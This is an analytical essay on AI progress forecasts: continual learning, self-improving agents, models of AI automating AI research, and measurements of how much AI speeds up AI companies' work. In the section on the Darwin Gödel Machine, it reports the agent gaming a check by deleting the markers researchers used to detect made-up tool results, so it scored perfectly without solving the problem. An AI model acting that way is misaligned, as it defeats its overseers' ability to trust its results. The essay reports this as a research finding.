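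From this Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. He also expected a large jump in value once models could learn on the job, since one model could combine what all its copies had learned. In a December 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he put human-level learning on the job another five to ten years away. He added that the gains from deploying more copies would probably diminish, with each of the second thousand AI consultants learning less than each of the first thousand.

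The newsletter Interconnects replied to the June essay that AI doesn't have to learn the way people do. It argued that models seem unable to learn a job mainly because nobody gives them the relevant information. By GPT-5 Pro's estimate, everything the newsletter had published came to about 500,000 tokens, which would fit in an existing model's context window, but its author had never tried giving a model all of it. He expected software to manage a user's context better in 2026, and models in 2027 to use that context well enough to seem to adapt quickly. He also quoted François Chollet, who had asked Patel how adapting to a new task differed from learning on the fly.

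*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes the same case by analogy with aeroplanes, which engineers built without flapping wings. Large context windows and good retrieval might similarly replace changing weights. But the paper also gives reasons for doubt, including the limited capacity of a window and the difficulty of finding the right information in a large store. Retrieval seems most likely to fall short on skills that people can't easily put into words, and on ideas far from anything in the training data. A page of notes can remind a model of a known method, but it is less clear that notes could replace the years a scientist spends becoming fluent in a new field.

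Karpathy revised part of his view within months. In December 2025 he went from writing about 80 percent of his code himself to delegating about 80 percent of it to agents, according to Fortune (2026). The following February, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that "coding agents basically didn’t work before December and basically work since". The models' weights still didn't change with use, so this advance didn't require continual learning. But his ten-year estimate had covered employees of every kind, and programming suits agents unusually well because the code and its tests are already in text files. The Decoder reports that the models' intelligence now seemed to Karpathy to be well ahead of the tools, integrations and workflows around them. This supports the newsletter's view that much of the remaining work is in the surrounding systems.

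Patel's original complaint still held in November 2026. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, seven famous maths problems with a million-dollar reward each, but can't be his video editor. The year's results are consistent with the 2025 argument, which never denied that models could solve hard, self-contained problems, but they show that such problems include far more valuable work than sceptics had assumed. GPT-6 Astra also learned ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people, so learning within a session is no longer an obvious weakness. It is still an open question whether models can retain what they learn for months.

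Patel now gives continual learning less weight in his timelines. He used to think AI needed it before it could transform the economy, but he now thinks AI might help to invent it. He argues that AI could automate AI research without learning on the job like a person, because much of that research has measurable goals, and that the automated researchers would then produce more general systems. This is the main reason he now expects superintelligence by 2030, as he explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

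### Changing the notes

Some systems already improve themselves in a limited way. Some change their notes, while others change their scaffold, the code that trains models, or their own weights. All of them try a change, measure the result and keep what helps.

An agent's notes are the easiest part of it to change. Chen and colleagues' forecasting agent built up its skills over three rounds, using 88, 186 and then 262 records of past forecasts.

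| Records used | Numerical error | Improvement since the previous round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.80% | |
| 88 | 2.40% | 0.40 points |
| 186 | 2.32% | 0.08 points |
| 262 | 2.28% | 0.04 points |

More than three-quarters of the improvement came in the first round. Chen and colleagues explain that the agent captured the most common patterns early, and that later skills mostly covered rarer subjects. The number of subject areas rose from 168 to 479, but few of the test questions came from the new ones. They also identify a ceiling on the gains, because written skills can only reorganise what the agent did in past attempts and can't produce strategies it has never tried. The scores improved steadily but at a falling rate, rather than accelerating, although Chen and colleagues describe the gains as compounding.

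### Changing the scaffold

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. The system picks a version of the agent from an archive, shows it records of its failures, and has it propose and write a change to its own code. It then tests the new version on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. The archive keeps weaker versions because a change that doesn't help at first can lead to a better one later. Since the agent improves itself by programming, a version that programs better should also be better at improving itself.

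Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on a set of SWE-bench tasks rose from 20 to 50 percent. The agent gave itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to generate several solutions and choose among them. Its language model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not change.

That model had already scored 49 percent on the full SWE-bench Verified test in 2024 with a simple scaffold that Anthropic's engineers wrote. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of tasks, but it suggests that the loop started with a poor scaffold and caught up with human engineers without clearly passing them. A run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Once the scaffold makes good use of a fixed model, further improvement has to come mostly from a better model, which this loop can't produce. In one experiment on reducing made-up tool results, the agent cheated by removing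 the markers that the researchers used to detect them, and it got a perfect score without solving the problem.

### Changing the code that trains models

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) improves algorithms. People supply a program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini models propose changes, the system scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. In one case, this process helped speed up the training of later Gemini models. AlphaEvolve found a method that sped up one calculation used in training by 23 percent on average and cut total training time by 1 percent.

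A 1 percent saving is worth a lot of money at Google's scale but adds little to overall progress. Ten such savings in a year would make training about 11 percent faster, while overall algorithmic efficiency grows three- to sixfold. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and wrote that the feedback loop took months, because a stronger AlphaEvolve requires a stronger Gemini. The method also needs a reliable automatic score, which rules out many research questions. METR (2026) cautions that such contributions are hard to compare with human effort, and that people mostly report the successes.

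The comparison is a little easier in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips as fast as possible. In an April analysis, METR (2026) found that 36 contributors had set 77 records in less than two years and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Easy and moderately difficult changes, such as switching to a newly released software library, made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas sped it up further by a factor of only about 1.5.

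Four of the records credit an AI agent and a person. One agent discovered that the compiled code had silently ignored a setting for months, and the human contestants had missed it. METR judged none of the four ideas to be deep, but recent human records looked similar, so these four cases can't show whether agents have shallower ideas than people. It is also unknown how much guidance and computing power the agents needed, or how often they failed.

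The contest suggests that a patient agent could contribute a lot without deep ideas. It is less clear how well this applies to leading models, because the contest model has 124 million parameters (weights) and some tricks that work at that size fail on models a thousand times larger. At least one trick did carry over. Muon, a method a contestant invented for updating weights, later helped to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

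### Changing the weights

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) has a model write its own training material. The model reads a passage, writes statements that follow from it, and trains on them. The researchers then test it on questions about the passage without showing it the text again. They reward statements that led to better answers, so the model gets better at writing useful ones.

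Training on the passage itself gave 33.5 percent correct answers, hardly more than no training at all. Training on the model's first attempts at statements gave 39.7 percent, and after two rounds of rewards it reached 47.0 percent. That was slightly better than training on statements from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The difficulty came when the model learned one passage after another, because each update made it worse at questions about the earlier ones. Testing a single update also took 30 to 45 seconds, which is slow for a process that needs thousands of trials. The experiment shows that a model can learn to teach itself, but not that it can keep doing so for months. (Google Research's *The sleep framework* is a newer attempt to help models retain what they have learned.)

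Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, on its own successful forecasts. The training set grew from 600 to 1,000 examples over two rounds. The Brier score on this experiment's questions improved from 0.651 to 0.636 and then to 0.630. The second gain was less than half the first, but two rounds are too few to establish a limit on further improvement.

The researchers suspected that an agent eventually learns little from a fixed set of questions, so they had it study its failures and write harder ones. The agent's accuracy dropped from 60 to 53 percent on the new questions, and training on them improved its Brier score by 1.6 percent more than ordinary training did. Writing its own questions therefore helped the agent a little, but people had designed the procedures for extracting lessons and updating weights, and the agent did not redesign them.

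Something outside each of these loops limited its pace: a fixed model, the next Gemini, the supply of new experience or the model's tendency to forget. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect such frictions to slow self-improvement eventually, giving it an S-curve, but think nobody knows how far it will get first. They also point out that AI can have a similar effect without rewriting itself, by producing better training data for the next generation of models, which is plausibly already happening. A large AI company can work on all four limits at once, so the small experiments are a poor guide to how fast its self-improvement could go.

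### Part of the trend or a separate date?

Forecasts that extrapolate time horizons include memory and tools in the trend. METR tests every model with a scaffold, and better note-taking can lengthen the horizon just as better training can. These forecasts assume that developers will keep finding improvements but don't specify which ones. The trend already includes past breakthroughs, such as the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, so adding a delay for the next one can count the same difficulty twice.

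The argument for a separate date is that METR's tasks begin from scratch, and the people it times are also new to them. The trend therefore compares AI with a skilled newcomer and can't show how fast AI is catching up with someone who has been in the job for years. This matters most for milestones that cover whole occupations, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. It matters less for the Automated Coder, because an AI company can document its own code thoroughly and train new models on it every few months.

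*AI 2027* combines the two approaches, basing its forecasts partly on the time horizon but also giving the breakthroughs their own dates. In its scenario, a model that trains continually on new data appears in January 2027, and one with a richer form of memory than written text follows in March. Patel likewise gave learning on the job its own date, 2032, and the rest of his timeline depended on it.

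However, even if AGI needs another breakthrough, it may not be far off. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the discoveries that led to today's models. The recent ones came an average of 3.5 years apart: the transformer (the network design behind language models) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. If discoveries of this size arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next four years is 68 percent. But the next discovery may not be the one AGI needs. If only one in three would be, the chance falls to 32 percent. The list was also compiled in hindsight and includes only ideas that worked, so the true rate for any particular missing ability is very uncertain.

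Both figures are based on the assumption that people keep making discoveries at the old pace. If AI takes over much of AI research first, the arrival date of continual learning will depend on when that happens and how much the research speeds up.

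## Models of AI speeding up AI research

How much AI research would speed up depends on whether the effort that AI adds outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good considered only the added effort. He argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In 1985, as Genewein and colleagues recount, Ray Solomonoff discussed the possibility that such a process would grow hyperbolically, reaching infinity at a finite date.

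In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model in which the pace of innovation depends on both the number of researchers and how much they have already discovered. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of model to AI and shows that Good's conclusion doesn't follow automatically, because progress could slow down even if AI did all of the research.

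In a July note on that paper, METR (2026) points out that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others require full autonomy or faster-than-exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up through AI alone, without more people or compute. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion when it comes from better algorithms, data and code and is fast enough to compress years of progress into months. Most of the debate concerns software because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas new chips and data centres take years.

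### The feedback equation

Let S be the level of AI software, measured for example by algorithmic efficiency. Its growth rate is

g = k × R^a / S^b

R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent a sets how strongly progress responds to effort, and b sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does it, R depends on how many AI researchers the available chips can run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of research. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers, while that many tokens would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI took no more compute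 to run than current models.

If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to S, and

g ∝ S^a / S^b = S^(a − b)

Progress speeds up if a is greater than b and fades if a is smaller. Researchers usually report the ratio r = a/b, called the returns to research, for which the threshold is 1. (Some improvements make models more capable rather than cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues treat these as if they also added researchers in proportion to S, which they call potentially questionable.)

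Each doubling of S takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the three cases look like this:

| | a − b = 0.2 | a − b = 0 | a − b = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 87% | 100% | 115% |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |
| Pace after ten doublings | 4 times the original | Unchanged | A quarter of the original |

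In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would take only 46 months. Software can't improve forever, so r must eventually fall below 1.

Chan and colleagues work through an example with a = 1.40 and b = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three fields of AI. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months. But an a of 1.40 means twice the effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is surprising because people working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. With a = 1 and the same ratio r, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months.

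These examples leave out the jump in research effort when AI first takes over the work. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. They expect software progress to become only about 8 times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because the compute for experiments stays the same.

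Such a jump can matter more in the first year than whether r is above 1. Suppose it cuts the doubling time from 4.5 months to 17 days. Even if every later doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before, S doubles ten times in the first year, which would take almost four years at today's pace. Growth would slow throughout that year but stay well above today's rate.

### Estimating the returns to research

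Past growth rates give a rough estimate of r. If software improves at a steady rate, extra research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, r equals the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. For example, if both triple each year, r is 1, which is the value Cunningham and colleagues use.

The hard part of estimating r is measuring research effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, first measure it by counting published papers. This gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimate is highest for language models, with a 90 percent interval of about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields start well below 1.

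Ho and Whitfill's other approach uses OpenAI's headcount and compute spending since late 2022. Headcount grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute spending 3.7-fold, while algorithmic efficiency across the industry roughly tripled each year. If compute has a two-thirds weight, research effort grew at a logarithmic rate of 1.15 a year and efficiency at 1.1, so r is about 0.96. Ho and colleagues' later estimate that efficiency grows sixfold a year would raise r to about 1.6. Uncertainty about past algorithmic progress alone could therefore put r on either side of the threshold.

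Both measures of effort also omit much of the relevant research. The paper count for language models excludes work in other fields, such as the computer vision research that introduced the residual connections used in transformers. The OpenAI figures exclude academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r.

Other errors would make r too high. Some methods, including the transformer, help large models much more than small ones, so growing compute accounts for some of the gains that these estimates attribute to research. But most estimates leave out improvements to scaffolds and later stages of training, an omission that would make r too low.

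A more basic problem is that economists developed Jones's model for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Applying it to a research workforce that grows a thousandfold in a few years is an enormous extrapolation.

### What happens if compute stays fixed?

AI researchers still have to test their ideas, and experiments need compute. A common way to include this is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which research effort is a product of labour L and compute C:

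R = L^0.55 × C^0.45

The exponents here are only illustrative. Doubling both inputs doubles R, but doubling labour alone raises it by 46 percent. If compute is fixed and AI labour grows in proportion to S, then

g ∝ S^(0.55a − b)

The threshold for r rises from 1 to 1/0.55, or about 1.8. In Chan and colleagues' example, the exponent changes from +0.39 to −0.24. Each doubling then takes 18 percent longer than the one before, rather than 24 percent less time, so progress slows.

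The exponents can be roughly inferred from spending, because a company that wants the most research for its money should spend on each input in proportion to its exponent. Ho and Whitfill estimate that leading companies spend about two-thirds of their research budgets on compute. That leaves an exponent of one-third for labour, so r would have to be above 3.

| Basis of the estimate | r as estimated | r with compute fixed and a labour exponent of one-third |
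|---|---|---|
| Published papers (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| OpenAI's staff and compute (Ho and Whitfill) | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| Several kinds of software (*GATE*) | 1.25 | 0.4 |
| Judgement based on several kinds of evidence (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 1.2, already adjusted for compute |

*GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the economy, takes its figure for the returns to research from a 2024 study of software such as computer vision and chess programs. Davidson and Houlden also start from past data and lower their estimate to account for compute, but then raise it because AI researchers would become smarter as well as more numerous. That upward adjustment is a major source of disagreement. Ho and Whitfill agree that greater intelligence could raise the returns a lot, but note that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower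 the returns.

Under Cobb-Douglas, a large enough increase in labour can always make up for missing compute. If the two substitute poorly, it can't. Economists describe this case with a more general function:

R = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and R approaches 2^(−1/ρ) × C. If L and C both start at 1 and ρ is −0.2, research effort can grow at most 2⁵ = 32-fold. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar result, that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. With ρ = −0.4, the limit on effort is less than sixfold.

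Once effort stops growing, progress must slow, however large a is, because ideas keep getting harder to find. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that progress could then explode only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. But in that case human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Even with a ceiling, progress could speed up greatly for a time. A company that reached half of a 30-fold limit would make a year's software progress in less than a month.

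*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) simplifies its forecasts by assuming that AI progress depends only on compute. This is the most pessimistic assumption, because if it were literally true, automating research would not speed up progress at all.

### Do labour and compute substitute for each other?

Whitfill and Wu studied the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to find out how easily AI companies can substitute compute for researchers. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period, so if substitution is easy, the companies should have bought much more compute for each employee.

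Whitfill and Wu found that researchers and compute can replace each other fairly easily when compute is measured in the ordinary way. The elasticity of substitution, which is 1 for Cobb-Douglas and higher when inputs replace each other more easily, was 2.58. They then assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run. The elasticity fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

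The data aren't good enough to show which result is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and because they lacked better figures, they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. An error in that fraction would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if the ratio changed, the second result could be badly wrong, because the assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance. A later Epoch AI estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for work other than final training runs.

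The strict version of the compute objection depends on whether small experiments are informative. If a company can learn what works at full scale from experiments a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many. A fixed thousandfold advantage raises the limit set by compute but doesn't remove it. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments. Scaling laws show that some such predictions already work.

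Chan and colleagues offer another reply by imagining the reverse change. If there were a tenth as many researchers today, or they worked a tenth as fast, AI progress would probably slow dramatically. It would be odd if cutting research effort mattered that much but adding to it hardly mattered. However, I find no direct evidence on what happens when effort rises above the present level, and the returns could plausibly flatten after another tenfold increase.

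Fixed compute could also limit how useful new algorithms are. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has been about 2.5-fold a year for large models and 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms stop helping until the company has enough compute for larger training runs. But developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were looking for them as their compute grew. With fixed compute, they would have a reason to look for methods that don't need larger runs.

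### Forethought, Epoch AI and METR

Davidson and Houlden, writing for the research organisation Forethought, are among the more confident that a software intelligence explosion will happen. In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, they combine the initial jump, the returns to research and an upper limit on software efficiency, drawing thousands of possible values for each. They give about a 60 percent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of overall AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Three years of progress at the recent rate is about a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. The least certain input is the upper limit, which they place between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first AI that can fully automate the research.

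Researchers who have written for Epoch AI are more doubtful. In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett questioned whether an explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, while Davidson and Houlden expect an improvement of at least several factors of ten. Ho and Whitfill think existing data can't settle the question and want experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover.

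Whitfill and Cunningham, both at METR, and seven other economists study the feedback that exists now, while people still do much of the research. They estimate how much a better model adds to research effort. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If r is 1, the acceleration sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which means an increase of about 15 percent per point.

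Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9 percent. Their estimate rests on a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, after a rise of 16 points since early 2025. At that rate, doubling efficiency adds only about 48 percent to research effort. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so the true figure is probably lower, but they expect it to rise as models improve.

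The 15 percent threshold is just as uncertain, because it is based on efficiency tripling each year. If efficiency grows sixfold and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to just over 9 percent, almost exactly the estimated figure. A tenfold rate, which one 2026 estimate supports, would lower it to about 7 percent. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

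The calculation therefore gives only weak evidence that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. In their July note, Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Long training runs

Training a leading model can take three months or more. If each generation had to wait for the previous one to finish, a company could produce only about four a year, however many AI researchers it had.

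Developers can avoid some of the delay from long training runs by improving an existing model with further training and better tools. They can also use efficiency gains to shorten the runs, though the model then improves less. With a 100-fold efficiency gain, for example, a company could use a factor of ten to cut a 90-day run to nine days and the other factor of ten to improve the model. Davidson and Houlden simulated this trade-off, and their main conclusions held.

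Experiments take time too, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill write that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. The feedback equation has no such limit, so it probably overstates the speed of the fastest phases. Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits how much extra effort can achieve, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

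### Research judgment

AI may master coding long before it acquires research taste. Whitfill points out that any essential task only people can do will limit the speed of research. If people have to do a tenth of the work at their present speed, research can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly.

That limit rises as AI takes over more tasks. Automating half of the remaining tenth would raise it to 20-fold. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an explosion can occur despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

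The evidence on AI's research judgment is mixed. METR compared spending on agents with spending on people in the NanoGPT speedrun, where human labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent speedup. Agents found their first improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars. This suggests that they exhaust the easy ideas quickly, though the result comes from a single run. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, however, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. That comparison tested the choice of a good next step, which is part of research judgment but easier than deciding what to study for the next year.

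Uneven AI skills could also produce a short burst of progress. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, total efficiency would only double. Progress would then stall until AI or people improved the other.

### Real-world data

Some researchers think most of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better data. If so, millions of AIs doing research in a data centre could run short of new data to learn from.

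Reinforcement learning can supply new experience in mathematics and programming. AI research has some of the same advantages, because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. The data objection is therefore weaker for AI research than for fields such as biology, where feedback is slow, noisy and expensive.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could improve quickly at algorithms, software and mathematics but still slowly at messier work. *State of play of AI progress*, from Interconnects, doubts even the narrow version and predicts that AI will become more reliable at many tasks without transforming any one field. The 2026 results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with that prediction.

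A narrow acceleration might broaden. Patel expects automated researchers to go on to produce more general systems. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this could happen if, for example, automated researchers trying to improve benchmark scores discovered how to build models that learn from much less data.

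## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

Estimates of AI's current effect on AI research range from a slowdown to a twelvefold speedup. Better tools explain part of the range, since the lowest figure dates from early 2025 and the highest from October 2026. The estimates also measure different things. A researcher can finish tasks three times as fast without doing three times as much valuable work. And a company whose researchers do three times as much valuable work won't improve its models three times as fast, because experiments still need compute.

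### Randomized trials

The most direct method is to randomly assign whether people may use AI and compare the results. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they already knew well. For each of 246 tasks, it randomly decided whether the developer could use AI (METR, 2025).

The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Dubach's review of such studies gives a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent, so a slowdown was likely but its size was very uncertain. A smaller experiment suggests that the extra time may have gone into repairing the AI's code. When METR gave some of the same tasks to an AI agent working alone, the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review (METR, 2025).

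This result is now mainly of historical interest. In February 2026, METR published a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, using tools from late 2025. Developers from the first trial now needed 18 percent less time with AI, which made them about 1.2 times as fast. New recruits needed 4 percent less time, which made them 1.04 times as fast. Both estimates have wide margins of error.

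These estimates are probably also too low. Developers in such a trial have to give up AI on about half of their tasks, and those who gain the most from AI are the least willing to do that. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) points out that working habits have also changed in ways that make time on a task a poor measure. For example, a developer who supervises four agents at once is working on four tasks in the same hour. METR believes that the gains are growing but no longer trusts this design to measure them. Neither trial covered the much stronger coding agents of 2026 or took place inside an AI company.

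### What researchers and engineers report

Surveys are cheap and can reach the people who matter most, but respondents have to imagine how their work would have gone without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked about speed and value separately, because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but the dashboard may add little to the project.

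The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. One version asked how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, the team would need to replace that person. In response to another version, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

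The figure for March 2025 is a reason for caution, because METR's trial found a slowdown at around that time. The two groups did different work, so the comparison is loose. But the developers in the trial overestimated their own gain by about 40 percentage points, even though they had just finished the tasks. METR's own employees, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

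People who like AI may also be more likely to answer the survey. Only about 2 percent of those METR emailed took part, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code. METR recommends that companies prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers over the people doing the work. For future surveys, it also proposes taking away some respondents' AI tools for a month, so that their answers about what the tools are worth have real consequences.

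Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In an internal survey in March 2026, the median answer was a fourfold increase in output. In October, staff answered informal Slack polls with emoji reactions, and the average answer for the company's most capable internal model was about 12 times, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A few very high answers can also raise an average much more than a median, so the two figures don't show that uplift tripled in seven months.

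Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the fourfold claim to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having no AI but technical employees who each do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, writing and thinking. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely. Staff may have meant that AI makes them four times faster at the tasks they now choose to do, which is compatible with a much smaller gain in value.

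Anthropic used an earlier staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models could not automate research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

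### Eight times as much code

Company records don't depend on memory or self-assessment. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged 8 times as much code per day into the company's shared software as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR used standard economic models to estimate what this implies for a researcher's total output.

In the simplest version, Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If code and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, output rises by

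U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that went to coding. The answer hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other work. If it replaces it poorly, researchers move their time to other work, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster to produce eight times as much code in the remaining hours. That gives a total uplift of 2.75. If code replaces other work easily, researchers spend nearly all their time on code, a speedup of only about 4 is enough, and the total uplift is 3.1.

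Kwa lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7 to account for AI helping less with difficult, high-stakes code. A more serious problem is that a line of code written in 2026 may not be worth as much as an older one. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If AI makes Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long for the same work, the middle of that range, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to about 2.

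However, wordiness can't easily explain how quickly output rose. It was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa doesn't think the newer models are much wordier. It is harder to rule out that staff are producing a lot of code that barely matters. Kwa's colleagues at METR, for instance, have used AI to build a visual map of a project's tasks and to redo a whole statistical analysis for one quick check.

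Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents, though some colleagues disagree with his assumptions. This estimate is considerably more credible than the fourfold self-report because it starts from a recorded quantity, but it still depends on researchers spending their time sensibly. To convert the uplift in researchers' labour into a change in the pace of research, Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its pace takes an uplift of 3.5.

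### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the pace of progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Claude for the work.

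Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A factor closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. In METR's main analysis, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, such as a different spread of task difficulty, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR says most of them fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's models have also nearly saturated its benchmarks, which makes recent scores less reliable.

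When METR includes models from all developers, the factor drops to 1.4. METR says this may be because the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also warns that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make an ordinary recovery look like an acceleration.

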